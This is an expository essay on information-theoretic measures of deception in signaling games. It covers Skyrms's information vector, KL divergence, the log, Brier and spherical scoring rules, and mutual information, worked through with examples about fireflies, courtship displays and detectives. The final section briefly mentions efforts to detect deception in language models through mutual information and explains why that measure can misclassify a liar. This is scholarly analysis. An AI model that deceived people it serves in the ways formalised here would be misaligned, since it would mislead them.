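# Information-theoretic definitions and measures of deception in signaling agents

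## What is a signaling game, and how is information measured in one?

People usually think of deception as intentionally making someone believe a falsehood. Since the 1990s, some biologists and philosophers have used a definition that depends only on how a signal affects its receiver and who benefits. In *Signals* (2008; final version published in 2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms represented communication with a simple mathematical model, the signaling game, and used information theory to measure in bits how much a signal changes a probability. With these tools, one can ask whether, and how much, a firefly, a bacterium, a computer program or any other sender of signals deceives.

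### Two definitions of deception

The dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad for most philosophers. It covers a white object that looks red in a certain light, and a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning David Lewis, and leaves a listener expecting C. S. Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a traditional definition that adds intention, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The attempt must succeed, but it need not involve a false statement, or any statement at all. A bachelor can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and a politician can deceive with a true sentence that suggests something untrue. Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information is deception. Chisholm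 and Feehan (1977) held that hiding part of a newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake is deception. Their critics answer that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, as someone who does not know the capital of Estonia differs from someone who thinks it is Riga.

Fireflies do not fit this definition. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Biologists call this deception, though nobody supposes the female has a view about what the male believes. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma. A definition that requires intention excludes the fireflies, but dropping the requirement means finding another way to tell deception from error. Most people who study human deception keep the requirement and give up on a theory that covers both humans and other animals.

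Bacteria also send and receive signals, in the form of chemicals, and Skyrms wanted a framework that would cover signaling "where no plausible account of mental life is available". One might at least argue that a firefly has something resembling beliefs, but the question hardly makes sense for a bacterium. A theory that includes bacteria therefore has to describe the effect of a signal without referring to beliefs, and Skyrms described it in terms of the probabilities of the states of the world.

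In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis state the resulting functional definition in three parts: a sender sends a signal to a receiver, the signal misleads the receiver, and the sender benefits from misleading it. The definition replaces false belief with a shift in probability. This is an improvement even for humans, because a big bet at the poker table can make an opponent fold without convincing him of anything. The definition also replaces intention with benefit, which likewise excludes accidents. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will reinforce the signal, which explains why the receiver keeps being wrong. Researchers disagree about how to define "mislead" and "benefit" exactly, and Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit requirement altogether.

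According to Fallis and Lewis, these are probabilities from the receiver's standpoint, even if the receiver has no opinions. For the sender, who has seen the actual state, every state already has probability zero or one. Assigning the probabilities is easier in a mathematical model, because the modeler stipulates them.

### The parts of the game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, illustrate them with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watches for the British army and hangs one lantern in the steeple if it comes by land and two if it comes by sea. Paul Revere, on the opposite shore, sees only the lanterns and rides to give the corresponding warning. The sexton is the sender and Revere is the receiver. The approach of the army is the *state*, the lanterns are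 the *signal* and the warning is the *act*.

To turn the story into a game one adds four things:

- a prior, meaning the probability of each state before any signal;
- the sender's policy, which gives the probability of each signal in each state;
- the receiver's policy, which gives the probability of each act after each signal;
- payoffs, which state how much each combination of state and act is worth to the sender and to the receiver.

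In some versions, sending a signal also reduces the sender's payoff. Either player's policy may be pure (one lantern whenever the army comes by land) or mixed (one lantern nine times in ten). Fallis and Lewis note that a mixed policy can mean either that each individual randomizes or that a fixed share of the population always does one thing while the rest always do another.

David Lewis studied games of pure common interest, in which both players want the receiver to choose the act that fits the state, so the sexton has nothing to gain from fooling Revere. In such games the meaning of a signal is a convention, and "one if by sea, two if by land" would have worked equally well. Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew each other to be rational, but players with no beliefs at all can also learn to signal. Skyrms describes players that learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender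 has one urn per state, holding balls of a different color for each signal, and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver has one urn per signal, with a color for each act. After every success, each player adds another ball of the color it drew to the urn it came from. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process converges with probability one on a system in which the receiver always chooses the right act.

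The same framework allows exploitation when interests diverge. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, model the firefly case as a game with four states: a *Photinus* female ready to mate, a *Photinus* female not interested, a *Photuris* female ready to eat, and a *Photuris* female not interested. There are two signals, the *Photinus* mating flash and no flash, and the male can either approach or not. Both the ready *Photinus* and the hungry *Photuris* flash, so a male that approaches a flash gains if the female is *Photinus* and dies if she is *Photuris*.

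### Bayes' rule and the courtship game

What a signal is worth as evidence depends on how the sender uses it. Bayes' rule makes the connection exact. If p(s) is the prior probability of state s, and p(m|s) the probability that the sender sends signal m in that state, then the probability of the state given the signal is

p(s|m) = p(s) × p(m|s) / p(m),

where p(m), the overall frequency of the signal, is the sum of p(s) × p(m|s) over all the states.

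A courtship game illustrates the rule. A quarter of the males are high quality and three quarters are low quality. A female can see whether a male performs a display, but she cannot observe his quality. High-quality males always display, and low-quality males display one time in three.

In an example population of twelve males, three are high quality and nine are low quality. All three high-quality males display, and so do three of the low-quality males. Half of the six displaying males are therefore high quality, so a display changes the probabilities of (high, low) from (1/4, 3/4) to (1/2, 1/2). The six males that do not display are all low quality, so the absence of a display changes the probabilities to (0, 1). For a display, Bayes' rule gives p(high | display) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

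This is the *true posterior*, which follows from the sender's actual policy. The probabilities a particular female arrives at are the *receiver's posterior*, q(s|m), and they may differ from the true ones. A female from a population in which low-quality males rarely display might put the chance that a displaying male is high quality at 0.9 when it is really 0.5. A receiver whose q equals p is *calibrated*. She need not do any arithmetic, since selection or long experience can lead her to the response that a calculation would give.

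Calibration creates a problem for any theory of deception. A fully calibrated male firefly would correctly treat the flash as evidence of "a receptive female or a hungry predator". Skyrms and Barrett observe that if the flash also meant this, no flash could ever be false. They therefore take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. On that account, the predator's flash is false because it means that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate.

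### Pooling, separating and hybrid equilibria

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. Signaling games tend to have several equilibria, which differ in how much the receiver can learn.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, find the main kinds of equilibrium in a single model. In the model, a child is either needy or healthy. It can send a costly signal or stay silent, and its parent then hands over a resource or keeps it.

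In a *pooling* equilibrium, the child behaves the same way in both states, for instance by never signaling, so the parent learns nothing and relies on the prior. In a *separating* equilibrium, the needy child signals and the healthy child stays silent, so the parent can always tell them apart. In a *hybrid* equilibrium, needy children always signal, some healthy children also signal, and parents respond to the signal only some of the time. Parents can then be sure that a silent child is healthy, but not that a signaling child is needy.

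In the courtship game, the sender's strategy has the hybrid pattern, and its proportions are stable for suitable costs and benefits. Economists call this pattern "partial pooling". *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses the term for an outcome in which the high type always sends a certain signal and the low type sends it with some probability, so a sender without the signal has zero probability of being the high type. Philosophers more often use the term for games with three or more states, in which two states always share one signal and another state has signals of its own.

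### Measuring information

Claude Shannon's 1948 paper defined information as a quantity calculated from the probabilities of events. Before then, according to the tutorial *Information Theory* (2018), people thought of information as "a kind of poorly defined miasmic fluid". The logarithms below are to base 2, so information is measured in bits.

**Surprisal** measures how unexpected a single event is. An event of probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p. Meeting a high-quality male, with probability 1/4, has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Meeting a low-quality one, with probability 3/4, has a surprisal of 0.415 bits.

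**Entropy** is average surprisal, and so a measure of how uncertain someone is before finding out:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

For the courtship game, the entropy of the states is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. Two equally likely states would have an entropy of 1 bit, and three would have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez gives this last figure as the least information that must pass from sender to receiver for the receiver to choose correctly every time, when each of the three states has a different right act.

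**Skyrms's information vector** describes what one signal does to each state separately. For every state it records the logarithm of the probability after the signal divided by the probability before:

log₂ ( p(s|m) / p(s) ).

A positive entry means that the signal made the state more probable, a negative entry means that it made the state less probable, and zero means that it left the probability unchanged. If a signal rules a state out, the entry is minus infinity. A display in the courtship game has the vector (log₂ 2, log₂ 2/3) = (1, −0.585). Shea and colleagues prefer to list the posterior probabilities, here (1/2, 1/2), which are easier to read but don't show the prior probabilities. Skyrms's test for misinformation roughly checks whether the vector's entries have the right sign given the actual state.

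**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** compares two whole distributions. It is the expected extra surprise, in bits, of someone who uses distribution q when p is correct:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ ( p(s) / q(s) ).

Skyrms defines the quantity of information in a signal as the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the average of the vector's entries weighted by the posterior probabilities. For a display, this is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.585) = 0.208 bits. The same formula can compare a receiver's beliefs with the true probabilities. For the female who puts the chance of high quality after a display at 0.9 when it is 0.5, the divergence is 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737 bits.

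KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because its value depends on the order of the distributions, it is not a true distance, though some writers call it one. Exchanging the prior and posterior lowers the divergence for a display from 0.208 to 0.189 bits and makes the divergence for no display infinite.

| Signal | Frequency | Posterior (high, low) | Skyrms's vector (high, low) | KL divergence from the prior |
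|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, −0.585) | 0.208 bits |
| No display | 1/2 | (0, 1) | (−∞, 0.415) | 0.415 bits |

**Mutual information** belongs to the whole practice of signaling rather than to one signal. It is the average of the KL divergences, weighted by how often each signal occurs:

I(S;M) = Σ p(m) D( p(s|m) ‖ p(s) ).

In the courtship game, the mutual information is 1/2 × 0.208 + 1/2 × 0.415 = 0.311 bits. Subtracting the average uncertainty after the signal from the uncertainty before it gives the same number. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit after a display and zero after no display, which averages to 0.5 bits, and 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. If all high-quality males displayed and no others did, the mutual information would be 0.811 bits. If every male displayed, it would be zero.

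Mutual information can also be calculated between signals and acts, or between states and acts. It is symmetric, so it measures correlation regardless of what causes what. Calcott and colleagues imagine a second signal that always matches the first but never reaches the receiver. This second signal has exactly as much mutual information with the receiver's act as the signal that causes the act.

These formulas don't include payoffs. Skyrms points out that signals can carry as much information as possible even when the receiver chooses the wrong act every time. Martínez thinks leaving out payoffs is a mistake, because what the two sides want to communicate, and how much, depends on their interests. The formulas also leave out the receiver's own posterior, unless someone inserts it as the second distribution in a KL divergence. The 0.311 bits in the courtship game depend only on the males,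 so the figure would be the same whether the females trusted every display or ignored them all.

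## When does a signal mislead its receiver?

The quantity of information in a signal measures how far the probabilities moved, but not whether they moved toward the truth. In the courtship game, a display makes high quality more probable regardless of which kind of male performs it. This moves the female closer to the truth if the male is high-quality and further from it if he is low-quality. Two-state cases like this are easy because one state gains any probability the other loses. With three or more states, a signal can make both the actual state and a false state more probable, and philosophers disagree about whether such a signal is misleading.

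### Skyrms's test

Skyrms defines misinformation strictly. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. In his information vector, this means that the actual state's entry is negative or another state's entry is positive. He counts misinformation as deception when the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

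His main example is a game with three equally likely states. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. A female signals to a male, who cannot see her type, and he then picks a place to mate. Each cell of the table gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
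| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the female is aquatic, both she and the male prefer the water. If she is terrestrial or amphibious, she does much better on the beach. He would do slightly better on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one.

In what we might call the pooled system, terrestrial and amphibious females both send signal M1, and aquatic females send M2. M1 raises the male's probabilities for terrestrial and amphibious from 1/3 to 1/2 each and lowers his probability for aquatic from 1/3 to 0. He then goes to the beach, which is worth 8 to him on average, while either alternative is worth 5. By Skyrms's test, M1 is misinformation whichever type sends it. When the female is amphibious, for instance, M1 raises the probability that she is terrestrial. She gets 10 instead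 of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms therefore counts M1 as deceptive.

The mixed system has three signals. Terrestrial females send M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send M3. After M1, the female is terrestrial with probability 7/9 and amphibious with probability 2/9. The beach is still the male's best choice, but only narrowly, since dry land would now give him an average payoff of 7.8. An amphibious female who sends M1 therefore lowers the probability of her own type from 1/3 to 2/9. Both systems are equilibria, and Skyrms's test classifies an amphibious female's M1 the same way in each. Fallis and Lewis think that she misleads the male only in the mixed system.

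### Three cups and a ball

They compare the pooled system to a game in which a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so her probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same change that M1 makes to the male's. It would be odd to say that the empty cup misled her, since she has learned one place where the ball is not. Yet one false location has become more probable. This happens whenever someone rules out a false possibility and at least one other false possibility remains, so a kind of evidence that can only help counts as misleading under Skyrms's test.

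Another problem with the test is that a shift in probabilities and its exact reversal can both count as misleading, even though they should not both take someone away from the truth. Suppose the first of three states is the actual one and some evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This counts as misleading because the second state has become more probable. If later evidence moves the probabilities straight back, that also counts as misleading because the third state has become more probable.

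Two misleading steps can add up to an improvement. Suppose further evidence moves the probabilities from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This step also fails the test, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is false. But together the two steps raise the actual state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower both false states from 1/3 to 1/4, which passes. In ordinary cases, two pieces of evidence can each mislead on their own but help in combination, usually because the second does not mislead anyone who already has the first. In this example, the second counts as misleading even for someone who has the first.

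These objections seem decisive against the test as a measure of accuracy. Still, the payoffs explain some of the test's appeal. With no signal, the male's best choice is the water, where he gets 10 if the female is amphibious. After M1 in the pooled system, he goes to the beach and gets 8. The signal made his probabilities more accurate but lowered his payoff in that state by 2, although his average payoff over all three states rises from 6.7 to 8.7. Martínez, who objects to leaving payoffs out of such measures, suggests that a distorted picture of the payoffs may matter more to a receiver than distorted probabilities.

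### Is universal deception possible?

In the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that lying whenever it is to one's advantage would be self-defeating if everyone did it. Other philosophers had already replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms wanted to show that it could also be an equilibrium. He modified the three-state game so that the sender sends misinformation in every state, to her own benefit, and neither side can do better by changing strategy.

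The result depends on the second half of Skyrms's test, because every signal in the modified game rules out one false state and so makes another false state more probable, as the empty cup does. Fallis objected in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that such signals only leave the receiver less informed than she could have been. Kant would not have called this deception, and most philosophers would call it withholding information.

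A calibrated receiver gives probability zero to any state in which the sender never uses the signal received. The states in which the sender does use it therefore have a total probability of 1 after the signal and had at most 1 before it, so they cannot all have become less probable. In the mixed system, for example, M1 lowers the probability of an amphibious female from 1/3 to 2/9 but raises that of a terrestrial one from 1/3 to 7/9. So if a misleading signal is one that lowers the probability of the actual state, no sender can mislead a calibrated receiver every time. Universal deception would require receivers who are wrong about how senders behave. Kant reached a similar conclusion, though about maxims and lies rather than probabilities.

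### Scoring accuracy

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that a misleading signal moves the probabilities away from the truth, and change the measure of distance. On their proposal, a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities less accurate. (A consequence they accept is that a *Photuris* female's flash does not mislead a calibrated male.) For the measure they turn to formal epistemology, the mathematical study of degrees of belief, where researchers use *scoring rules*. A scoring rule takes a set of probabilities and the actual state and returns a number for inaccuracy. Writing s* for the actual state and q for the probabilities, the three best-known rules are:

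- the log rule, −log₂ q(s*);
- the Brier rule, (1 − q(s*))² plus the sum of q(s)² over the false states;
- the spherical rule, 1 − q(s*) / √(Σ q(s)²), where the sum runs over all the states.

All three assign zero inaccuracy to someone who is certain of the truth. They are also *strictly proper*, which means that a person always expects her own probabilities to be less inaccurate than any others. The simpler rule 1 − q(s*) lacks this property. Under that rule, a person who gives one state probability 0.6 and the other 0.4 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.48, which she could lower to 0.40 by becoming certain of the likelier state without any new evidence.

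The log rule is closely related to KL divergence. Let t be the distribution of someone who knows the truth, with probability 1 on s* and 0 everywhere else. In the formula for D(t‖q), every term except the one for s* has a weight of zero, which leaves

D(t‖q) = 1 × log₂ ( 1 / q(s*) ) = −log₂ q(s*).

Skyrms already used KL divergence to measure how much information a signal carries, so Fallis and Lewis suggest that it would have made sense for him to use the log rule to decide when a signal misleads. A signal would then mislead exactly when it lowers the probability of the actual state, which is the first half of Skyrms's test without the second.

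The log-score change is the inaccuracy before the signal minus the inaccuracy after it:

log₂ ( q(s*|m) / q(s*) ).

For a calibrated receiver, this quantity is the actual state's entry in Skyrms's information vector. An amphibious female's M1 has a value of log₂(3/2) = +0.585 bits in the pooled system and log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits in the mixed system.

Log-score changes add up over successive signals. If a receiver's probability for the actual state goes from q₀ to q₁ and then to q₂, the intermediate value cancels:

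log₂(q₁/q₀) + log₂(q₂/q₁) = log₂(q₂/q₀).

The two steps classified as misleading under Skyrms's test change the log score by +0.263 and +0.322 bits, which add up to +0.585, the change from 1/3 to 1/2. If the first step is then reversed, the changes cancel. Brier and spherical changes add up in the same way, since each is also a difference between two scores. The log rule differs in that the change depends only on the ratio of the new to the old probability of the actual state. Doubling that probability adds one bit whether it goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8, regardless of how the probabilities of the false states change.

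### Where the rules agree and where they part

Often there is no need to choose a rule. Fallis and Lewis argue that an amphibious female's M1 in the mixed system is misleading by any reasonable measure. They compare the male's prior and posterior with an intermediate distribution, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The posterior, (7/9, 2/9, 0), puts less probability on the truth and more on a false state than the intermediate distribution does, so it is clearly less accurate. The prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), puts the same probability on the truth as the intermediate distribution, but spreads the rest evenly over two false states instead of putting it all on one. Some rules ignore how probability is spread over the false states, and the others favor an even spread, so the prior is at least as accurate as the intermediate distribution and therefore more accurate than the posterior.

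Martínez works through a similar case, in which a signal moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0) when the second state is actual. This is misleading under all three rules. The table compares it with three other shifts. A positive number means the receiver has become more accurate.

| Before | After | Actual state | Log (bits) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | second | +0.585 | +0.167 | +0.130 |
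| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | second | −0.152 | −0.313 | −0.183 |
| (0.30, 0.69, 0.01) | (0.28, 0.36, 0.36) | first | −0.100 | +0.189 | +0.083 |
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | first | +0.807 | −0.023 | +0.087 |

The rules give different results in the third row. Suppose a detective gives three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry, probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. Tom did it. Someone sends her a false tip about Harry, and her probabilities change to 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. Under the log rule, the tip has misled her slightly, because she now thinks Tom a little less likely. Under the Brier and spherical rules, it has made her more accurate, because she is now much less wrong about Dick.

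There is a case for each verdict. The tip raised an innocent man's probability of guilt from 1% to 36% and drew attention away from the culprit, which sounds like misleading someone. But a detective who was about to arrest Dick is probably better off with the tip. Fallis and Lewis do not say which rule is correct, and they even doubt that lowering the probability of the actual state always misleads.

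The fourth row shows a problem for the Brier rule. Lewis and Fallis (2021), in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, use the same three suspects, and Tom is still the culprit. The detective starts with probabilities of 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. Conclusive evidence then clears Harry without changing the ratio of Tom's probability to Dick's. Her Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.13 because so much probability is now on Dick. With more suspects, this can happen repeatedly. Suppose that Tom starts out one third as probable as each of the others, and that evidence clears the innocent suspects one at a time. Her Brier inaccuracy rises each time until the last innocent suspect is cleared, when it drops to zero. Under this rule, an informant who truthfully cleared them one by one would be misleading her with every message except the last. Under the log and spherical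 rules, eliminating a false state never counts as a loss.

In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) found the same pattern in the history of science. In 1887 the Michelson-Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, but it could not distinguish between an ether that the Earth drags along and no ether at all. There is in fact no ether, but few physicists at the time would have thought that likely. With illustrative probabilities of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 for each kind of ether, the result nearly doubles the probability of the truth, yet the Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.38 to 1.69. Inaccuracy can also rise when the truth starts out much more probable. In their example about vaccines and autism, the true hypothesis starts at 0.45, and ruling out the vaccine as a cause still raises the Brier inaccuracy slightly, from 0.555 to 0.562.

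The Brier rule has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of axioms that single it out, and Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls Lewis and Fallis's conclusions "somewhat hasty". Dunn's *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019) objects that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. If a train leaves at 9:00, someone who expects it at 9:05 is better off than someone who expects it at noon, even if both give 9:00 the same probability. None of the three rules accounts for this. Dunn recommends giving extra weight to the propositions that matter most.

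The point is also fair for the log rule, but it does not answer all the counterexamples to the Brier rule. Lewis and colleagues applied such weights to Foucault's 1850 experiment, which eliminated Newton's particle theory of light in favor of Huygens's wave theory. Photons share something with each theory, so neither is obviously closer to the truth, and the weighted inaccuracy still rose from 1.312 to 1.904.

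The log rule avoids these counterexamples only in the simple form given above, which depends only on the probability of the actual state. Lewis and Fallis show that a symmetric version, which adds a logarithmic penalty for the probability of each false state, can count the elimination of a false state as a loss. The simple log rule seems better for signals, since a sender who truthfully rules something out should not count as misleading anyone. A small negative change like the detective's is weaker evidence of misleading than a change that is negative under all three rules.

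### Three uses of KL divergence

KL divergence can measure at least three different things about a signal. They are easy to confuse because they use the same formula with different distributions.

Skyrms's quantity of information, D(q(s|m)‖q(s)), measures **how far the signal moved the receiver**, but not whether her probabilities became more accurate. A large divergence therefore shows that the signal had an effect, but isn't evidence of deception. For example, the shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a divergence of 0.704 bits whatever the actual state is. If the first state is actual, the receiver's log score has improved by 1.07 bits, and if the second is, it has worsened by 0.152 bits. Divergences also don't cancel when the receiver returns to her original probabilities. Moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) has a divergence of 0.063 bits and moving back has one of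 0.070, for a total of 0.133 bits.

**How far the receiver is from the truth** is D(t‖q), the log rule. Judging whether a signal misled him requires the change in this figure, because he may have been even further from the truth before the signal. In the pooled system, a male who has received M1 from an amphibious female is still 1 bit from the truth, but he started 1.585 bits away. Calculating the change requires the receiver's probabilities before and after the signal, as well as knowledge of the actual state.

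The other difficulty is that the log-score change becomes infinite when the receiver gives the true state zero probability. Consider a female in the courtship game who trusts displays too much and meets a displaying male of low quality, a state to which she initially gives a probability of 3/4. If the display lowers this probability to 0.1, the log-score change is −2.9 bits, and if it lowers it to 0.001, the change is −9.6 bits. If she becomes certain that he is high quality, the change is minus infinity. She would presumably mate with him in all three cases. A single infinite loss also makes the average loss infinite, so a sender who caused one such error in a million signals would look as bad as a sender who caused one every time.

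A calibrated receiver never has this problem, because she gives some probability to every state in which the sender sometimes uses the signal. For other receivers, one can set a minimum probability, but the minimum then determines the loss. The certain female loses 6.2 bits with a minimum of 0.01 and 12.9 bits with a minimum of 0.0001. The Brier rule avoids the problem because Brier inaccuracy never exceeds 2.

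D(a‖q) measures **how far the receiver's probabilities, q, are from the sender's own, a**. On this criterion, a sender deceives if it expects its signal to increase the divergence. In a standard signaling game the sender has seen the state, so a equals t and the measure reduces to the log rule. The two measures can differ when the sender is unsure or wrong about the state.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.9 and says so, and a listener raises her own probability from 0.5 to 0.9. It stays dry, and her log score falls by 2.32 bits. The forecast misled her, but her divergence from the forecaster's belief fell from 0.531 bits to zero, and nobody would accuse him of deceiving her. Now suppose he instead tells her that it will probably be dry, and she lowers her probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.1. If it stays dry, the lie improves her log score by 0.85 bits but increases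 her divergence from his belief to 2.54 bits. The divergence criterion counts this as deception. The traditional and functional definitions count it only as attempted deception, because he did not mislead her.

Using the sender's belief as the standard can make an honest signal count as deceptive when the receiver knows more than the sender. Suppose a driver describes a noise to a mechanic, and before the description both think the brakes and a wheel bearing are equally likely causes. The driver expects that the mechanic will then be 95% sure of the right answer, whichever it is. The divergence of her belief from the driver's even odds will rise from zero to 1.20 bits, so the criterion as stated classes the description as deceptive. The criterion can be fixed by using the change the driver expects in the mechanic's log score, given that her conclusion will depend on what is actually wrong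 with the car. That change is +0.93 bits, an improvement, so the description no longer counts as deceptive.

The infinite penalty is a bigger problem here than it is for distance from the truth, because it can apply even when the sender's statement is true. Suppose a man who is 99% sure that a shop is open tells a friend, "It's open." She had thought open and closed equally likely, and now gives open a probability of 0.999. Her divergence from his belief drops from 0.92 bits to 0.02. But if she becomes certain that the shop is open, the divergence is infinite, because she gives zero probability to its being closed and he gives 0.01. By this criterion, he deceived her if he expected her to trust him that much, even if the shop is open.

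## Does mutual information reveal deception?

Mutual information can be calculated from a record of which signals the sender sent in which states, whereas the log-score change depends on the receiver's probabilities, which are hard to observe. Researchers have tried to detect deception with simulated shoppers and with language models by looking for signals that carry less information about the truth. But a liar's signals can carry just as much information as an honest sender's, as a short derivation shows.

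### What a receiver gains on average

Suppose the receiver starts with the correct prior. Multiplying and dividing by the true posterior splits her log-score change into two parts:

log₂ ( q(s|m) / p(s) ) = log₂ ( p(s|m) / p(s) ) − log₂ ( p(s|m) / q(s|m) ).

Now average both sides over every combination of state and signal, weighted by how often each occurs. The p(s|m)/p(s) part averages to the mutual information. The p(s|m)/q(s|m) part averages, for any one signal, to the KL divergence of the receiver's posterior from the true one. The result is

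average log-score change = I(S;M) − Σ p(m) D( p(s|m) ‖ q(s|m) ).

Since KL divergence is never negative, the mutual information is the most any receiver could gain. The sum is how much a receiver loses by misreading the sender, and it is zero only if the receiver is calibrated.

The same identity appears in other fields. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use it to estimate mutual information in machine learning. Rivoire (2015), in *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics*, finds it in the growth of populations that respond to a cue from their environment. If offspring do not inherit their parents' type and no type is better overall, the growth rate rises by the mutual information between cue and environment and falls by the loss from misreading the cue. John Kelly analyzed an older case in 1956, in which a gambler bets all his capital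 on a horse race, splitting it among the horses in proportion to his probabilities, at odds that match the prior. His capital then doubles with each bit he gains in log score and halves with each bit he loses.

In the courtship game, a calibrated female's log score changes by +1 bit when a high-quality male displays, −0.585 bits when a low-quality male displays, and +0.415 bits when a low-quality male does not. These make up a quarter, a quarter and half of her encounters, so the average is

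1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−0.585) + 1/2 × 0.415 = 0.311 bits,

which is the mutual information. A calibrated receiver is therefore never misled on average. This holds for each signal separately, since displays alone improve her log score by an average of 0.208 bits. Yet one encounter in four leaves her less accurate than before. Fallis and Lewis have such cases in mind when they assume that receivers respond as if they knew the sender's strategy. A poker player who knows that his opponent bluffs can still fall for a bluff.

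Large losses must be rare for a calibrated receiver. The ratio p(s)/p(s|m) averages at most 1 over all her encounters, so it can reach 2ᵏ or more in at most one encounter out of 2ᵏ. Losses of 10 bits or more therefore occur in at most about one encounter in a thousand.

These results don't depend much on the choice of scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, the calibrated female's inaccuracy falls by an average of 0.125. Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue more generally in *Justifying conditionalisation* that updating by Bayes' rule maximizes expected epistemic utility, of which accuracy is the main example.

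The receiver's prior does not have to be correct either. Suppose a female thinks that half of all males are high quality, when only a quarter are, but knows how often each kind displays. After a display, she puts the probability of high quality at 3/4, when the correct value is 1/2. Her log score still improves by 0.396 bits on average, which is more than a calibrated female gains, because the frequency of displays also corrects her mistaken prior. In general, a receiver who applies Bayes' rule, and whose prior does not rule out a state that occurs, can be misled on average only if she is wrong about the sender's policy.

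How far a receiver can misread signals and still gain information depends on how much information the signals carry. A female who puts the chance of high quality at 0.9 after a display, but correctly treats a male that doesn't display as low quality, loses 0.737 bits per display through her misreading. That is 0.368 bits per encounter, which leaves an average change of −0.057 bits. If she instead put the chance anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.88, the average change would be positive.

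### Senders that mutual information misclassifies

For example, a sender might know which of two equally likely states is the actual one and always report the other. The receiver is a *naive listener*, a modelled receiver who assigns every statement the same high probability of being true, here 0.9. Each statement lowers her probability for the actual state from 0.5 to 0.1, so her log score changes by log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. But the mutual information between state and statement is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely states, because anyone who knows the sender's policy can work out the state from the statement. The naive listener's loss from misreading the statement is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, and subtracting this from the mutual information gives the change in her log score, 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits.

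This sender is like a racetrack tipster who always names the loser of a two-horse race. A gambler who bets 90% of his money on the named horse and 10% on the other is left with a fifth of his money, because the winning bet returns twice its stake. A gambler who has noticed the pattern bets everything on the other horse and doubles his money.

| Sender's policy | Mutual information (bits) | Naive listener's average log-score change (bits) |
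|---|---|---|
| Always states the truth | 1 | +0.85 |
| States the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 | +0.53 |
| States the opposite half the time | 0 | −0.74 |
| States the opposite nine times in ten | 0.53 | −2.00 |
| Always states the opposite | 1 | −2.32 |
| Makes the same statement in both states | 0 | −0.74 |

As lies become more common, mutual information falls until the sender lies half the time and then rises again. It is the same for a sender who lies one time in ten as for one who lies nine times in ten, because mutual information measures how well the statements predict the state, regardless of what they mean to the listener.

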